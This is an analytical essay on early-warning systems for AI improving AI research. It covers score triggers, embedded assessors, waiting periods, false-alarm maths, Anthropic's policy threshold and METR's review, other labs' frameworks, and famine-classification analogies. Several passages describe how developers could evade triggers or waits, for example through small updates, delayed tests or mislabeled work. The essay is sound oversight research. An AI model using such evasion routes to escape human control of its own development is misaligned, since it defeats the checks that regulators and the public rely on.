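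Companies could also avoid a score trigger by improving their models in small steps. If the trigger is a gain of five points and a company makes four updates worth two points each, no single update sets it off, though the model has gained eight points. Measuring each gain from the last report instead of the last version fixes this. Noise in the scores is harder to fix, because a low trigger would often go off by chance and a high one would miss real gains.

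The developer runs the tests that show whether a trigger has been met, so it can delay a report by delaying a test. A regulator could limit the delay by requiring a report every quarter, and an earlier one if a trigger is met.

### Assessors who are already inside

An embedded assessor with continuous access could see test results at the same time as staff. METR's review came 113 days after the cut-off date of Anthropic's August report, and 28 of those days passed before METR's team started work. Continuous access would have removed that delay and probably shortened the 78 days of work that followed, since assessors who stay don't have to relearn the company's systems for each review.

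The public might not learn anything sooner, because the developer's right to redact could delay publication. One solution would be to let the assessor tell a regulator immediately that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, and to settle later which details to publish.

The shortage of assessors would also limit this option. According to a statement Haggstrom quotes in *The situation we are in*, METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. If assessors get more data than they can read, the delay moves from getting access to analyzing the data.

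### A wait before a model helps build the next

A waiting period delays the event that people need to be warned about, while the other options are meant to deliver information sooner. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without effective human control. One such limit would bar companies from using a new frontier model to improve later ones for a fixed period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic would wait only 14. Constantin writes that Amodei called the shorter period an experiment and said the company might extend it.

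Amodei presents the wait as a way to slow development, but it would also give assessors time to work. How much they could do would depend on how long the wait lasted.

| Check, with the time METR needed | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon evaluation (at least one to two weeks) | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report (29 days) | No | Yes | Yes |
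| Assessment at Anthropic, including publication (85 days) | No | No | Barely |

A 14-day wait gives assessors enough time to run automated tests if they get the model on the first day and nothing goes wrong, but not enough to study a worrying result. Longer waits would allow a real check but would slow the company much more. If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would leave it 106 days to use each model for research before the next one was ready, and a 90-day wait would leave only 30. The company could keep using older models during the wait.

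Competition is the most obvious objection to a longer wait. The Straits Times treats the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic from investors and rivals. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that was alone in waiting 90 days could lose most of its lead. Critics raised the same problem when Anthropic discussed a pause in June. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a pause "literally impossible" because some rivals would never slow down. The objection is weaker if the law makes every American developer wait, but foreign companies could still catch up.

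A developer could also keep to the wording of the rule but avoid its purpose. Anthropic's 14-day period starts when training ends, so a company could use an unfinished version of the model for research before the period begins. Staff could mislabel work on a new training method as safety research, as they could in an audit of computing power.

Waiting periods can even leave the public less informed. According to Constantin, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. During such a pause, METR's chart of public models falls further behind the company's best model. A wait would therefore do more for monitoring if it began with a confidential notice to a regulator and could not end until an assessor had received the model and finished agreed tests.

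## When an indicator counts as a warning

Amodei's waiting period would begin with every new frontier model, whatever it can do. Most warning systems instead go off when an indicator passes a threshold, a value chosen in advance at which someone is supposed to act. Such a system can produce a false alarm, where the indicator passes the threshold although the danger is absent, or a miss, where the danger arrives but the indicator hasn't passed the threshold.

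### False alarms and misses

Suppose there is a 5% chance each quarter of a dangerous jump in AI capabilities. A regulator's indicator crosses its threshold in 90% of the quarters with a jump, but also in 10% of the quarters without one. Over 1,000 quarters, the regulator could expect these results:

| | Jump | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |

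Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real, so an alarm means a 32% chance of a jump. Most alarms are false because quiet quarters far outnumber quarters with a jump. Over eight quiet quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. A quarter without an alarm is more informative, since the chance of a jump is then only 0.6%.

The regulator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more jumps.

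| Threshold | Jumps caught | False alarms per quiet quarter | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of a false alarm in eight quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 25% | 17% | 90% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 32% | 57% |
| High | 70% | 2% | 65% | 15% |

The best choice depends on what each error costs. If acting needlessly costs C and failing to act costs L, the regulator should act when the probability of a jump is above

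C / (C + L)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified once the chance of a real danger exceeds 10%, so a 32% chance is more than enough. A weak alarm can justify demanding more tests, because that does little harm if the alarm is false, but halting a company's training runs would do far more harm and needs better evidence.

If a second indicator with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the chance of a real jump would rise from 32% to 81%, provided that the two indicators' errors were independent. The errors of AI indicators are often not independent. For example, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both rely heavily on programming tasks, so a change in how developers train models for these tasks could raise both.

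All these rates are guesses for AI, because nobody has a record of dangerous jumps in capabilities to test a threshold against. Economists, by contrast, can test a warning signal such as the credit-to-GDP gap against dozens of past banking crises.

### Anthropic's definition

The best-documented AI threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a week before the cut-off date of the August risk report. Under this version, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Dramatic acceleration has two conditions:

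- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares this rate with both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".
- AI's part in research and engineering must plausibly explain much of the doubling, so extra staff or computing power alone would not count. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

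Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold scale-up. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold scale-up.

As in Kwa's formula, researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive to reach this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the required gain at four to nine times. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, training methods have to improve two to three times as fast, and Cotra squares that number because experiments need computing power as well as labor. Cotra thinks the required gain may now be about ten times, because each further improvement is harder to find. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about 12 times. If they were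 right, the company was close to its threshold, not six times past it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August 2026 *Risk Report* that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

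METR was right about this. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it didn't show how close the guess was to the threshold. If the error in an estimate of 1.97 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the true value has a 46% chance of being above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance, but not to zero. The company could have published its estimate and the probability that the true value was above the threshold without revealing to rivals how to train a better model.

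In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to come before the danger. Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, explains that crossing it is "a potential early warning", not evidence that the threat has arrived. The company worries most about self-reinforcing AI progress that produces a scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year.

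The warning may not come very early, though. Its threshold is twice the normal pace of progress. If normal progress is ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, then a thousandfold gain in a year, the lower end of the danger, is only about 3.1 times the normal pace. METR's range for Anthropic's actual pace in October extended to about three times its earlier rate. The ninefold baseline is only an illustration, but a company could pass quickly from the warning threshold to the danger.

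ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" with less confidence than before, because its models had reached the ceiling on its best task-based tests. A newer test, CoBench, measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%, well above Model 2's 62.8%.

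### Who declares a crossing

In early November, Anthropic warned in an amended investor prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed it. Cotra had not taken part in METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from the following week. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

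The definition allows this because Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling. A threshold that includes expectations can give an earlier warning, but outsiders cannot check a company's expectations about models it hasn't built. Anthropic declared the crossing 118 days after the cut-off date of a report in which it had privately considered a crossing plausible. It could have declared the crossing earlier or later, since its policy lets the company decide. METR could publish its disagreement but could not declare a crossing itself.

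People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about whether they meet the definition. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was twice as fast as before, and would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. The pace was therefore only about 1.7 times what Anthropic could now expect without AI. The policy seems to require a doubling relative to both the past pace and the pace expected without AI. A strict reader could therefore conclude that the observed pace had not crossed the threshold in October, although Cotra concluded that it had.

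Anthropic's policy links the threshold to plans for stronger security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic tests of whether the company's models behave as intended, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training models. The policy also recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them if other developers don't.

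### Changing the definition

Anthropic has revised this threshold several times. In an older version of the policy, a model would have met it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically increasing the rate of scaling. Under version 3.4, either the model must be able to replace the entire research staff or overall progress must double. When Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026, it called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

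A company can have good reasons to change a threshold. The April wording followed readers' complaints that the previous wording was unclear, and a definition that nobody can apply is useless as a warning. But a company that expects its model to cross a threshold also has a motive to change it. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to modify or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to take precautions with a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but thinks companies should need much stronger reasons when a model is about to cross a threshold.

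Anthropic's changes are easy to trace because its policy page lists earlier versions, along with copies that mark the changes. Version 3.4 was still in force on December 2, so the company had not moved the threshold in the weeks after declaring it met. A further safeguard would be to judge each model under both the old and new definitions for one reporting period, much as METR published old and new time horizons side by side.

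### Thresholds at other companies

Anthropic's policy is unusually specific for the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

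The study recommends that a company state how much risk it will accept and pair each danger threshold with a required level of protection. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must achieve the matching level of protection or pause. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, which could lead all of them to lower their standards. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

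The scores involve some subjective judgment and measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. The scores also predate February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

The thresholds for AI research are hard to compare because companies measure different things.

| Framework | Threshold for AI research |
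|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model is as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes one-fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
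| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past, or could automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold. It would probably also cross Google DeepMind's, which uses the word "substantially" without giving a number. It would not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which requires a fivefold speed-up. Regulators therefore can't treat a crossing at one company as equivalent to a crossing at another.

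A precise number can still measure the wrong thing. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said that to be released, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Anyone with the questions can check this, but the result measures how often the model refuses, not how much it knows, so a very dangerous model with good refusal training would pass.

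Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests below the level it considers dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed one for hacking ability. The company concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level but that a successor might within months, and it responded by testing more often. That is a sensible first response to a trigger that will often give false alarms, because extra testing takes little effort.

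### How analysts classify famine

Famine analysts also have to decide when incomplete data justify an alarming word, often while a government disputes the answer. Most use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system run by a partnership of United Nations agencies, aid groups and other organizations. It has five phases, from minimal food problems to famine. An area is in famine when it meets three conditions:

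- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight for their height;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

Requiring three kinds of evidence protects against false alarms. Disease can raise the death rate even where there is enough food, and a household survey can exaggerate hunger if people hope their answers will bring aid. When analysts have clear evidence for only two conditions, they can still classify a famine with "reasonable evidence" if other information suggests the area has probably met the third.

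If the analysts who study a country find a famine, or can't agree on whether there is one, the evidence goes to the Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent experts, for a final decision. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent step, since outside experts can review the company's reasoning but the company makes the final decision.

Sudan shows how the system works when data are scarce. In February 2024, during the civil war, Médecins Sans Frontières reported a death rate of 2.5 per 10,000 people a day in Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people in Darfur. That was above the famine threshold for deaths, but fighting and restrictions on access made it hard to collect further evidence. On August 1, almost six months later, the committee concluded that there was famine in the camp. Sudan's government rejected the finding, and in December it withdrew from the IPC system, a day before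 the committee reported famine in five areas.

In August 2025 the committee found famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. Weighing and measuring the height of enough children was impractical, so analysts measured the circumference of their upper arms. The famine threshold for that measure is 15% of children malnourished, compared with 30% for weight and height. Analysts also had to infer the death rate from partial evidence. Israel accused the IPC of lowering its standard, and the IPC replied that its rules had long allowed the arm measurement. The IPC could make that defense because the rule was written before the dispute, which is a good reason for AI developers to decide in advance what they will do when their preferred test stops working.

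The most serious criticism of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is that it confirms famine too late. In an area with 500,000 people, meeting the death threshold alone takes 100 deaths a day. The United Nations declared a famine in Somalia in July 2011, after months of warnings. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people died in the crisis, roughly half of them before the declaration. IPC guidance is for governments and donors to act in the third and fourth phases, but they often wait until famine is declared.

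The thresholds may also influence the estimates. In 2025, the economists Erin Lentz, Kathy Baylis, Hope Michelson and Chungmann Kim reported that IPC analyses had missed about one in five people who urgently needed help. Areas bunched just below the 20% line that would have put them in the third phase, which suggests that analysts leaned toward the lower phase when the data conflicted. The pollution auditors in Gujarat also reported many values just below a legal limit, although they had a financial motive to do so.

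### Fixed triggers and expert judgment

A fixed trigger is hard to dispute afterward. If Anthropic had promised to act whenever a named indicator exceeded 1.9, a result of 1.97 would have required action, however much error the company thought likely. Outsiders can check whether a company followed such a rule, and the company can prepare its response in advance. A fixed trigger also allows a faster response, because no committee has to meet first.

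But a fixed trigger can miss a disaster that doesn't fit its definition. In 2017 the World Bank created a fund to pay for responses to epidemics, partly through insurance with strict triggers. For Ebola, the insurance would pay only after at least 250 deaths in one country and 20 in a second. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people but very few across the border, so the insurance did not pay out, although a separate pool of cash did. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the triggers were not met until the end of March 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

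AI indicators stop being useful sooner than death counts do, so fixed triggers are even riskier for AI. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified would have seemed a reasonable trigger in 2024, but faulty and memorized problems later made the score almost meaningless. The proposed limits based on pretraining loss can also fail, because a company can make the loss look worse without making its model less capable.

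Experts can notice these problems and consider evidence that no rule anticipated. METR relied on judgment when it doubted Anthropic's staff survey but still agreed that the risk was very low. But experts also tend to wait for one more piece of evidence, especially if a warning will be expensive or unpopular. Those who work for the company that would bear the cost have another reason to decide that an ambiguous result falls just short of a warning.

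The two methods work best at different stages. A fixed trigger should start an outside review, since a false alarm would waste only a few weeks of work. Reviewers should then decide whether the evidence supports anything more drastic, and should also be able to start a review without a trigger. For Anthropic's threshold, the trigger could be a 25% chance that progress has doubled. The company's private estimate in August would probably have met that condition, and a review could have begun that month before anyone settled whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03.

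It is hard to judge afterward whether such a system worked, because a successful warning can look like a false alarm. In September 2022, the IPC projected famine in two districts of Somalia by the end of the year. Aid increased, and analysts never classified a famine there, although researchers estimated that the drought caused about 43,000 deaths across the country that year. If a company slows down after an AI warning and no disaster follows, its investors will ask whether the warning was a false alarm, and the company won't be able to prove that it was necessary.
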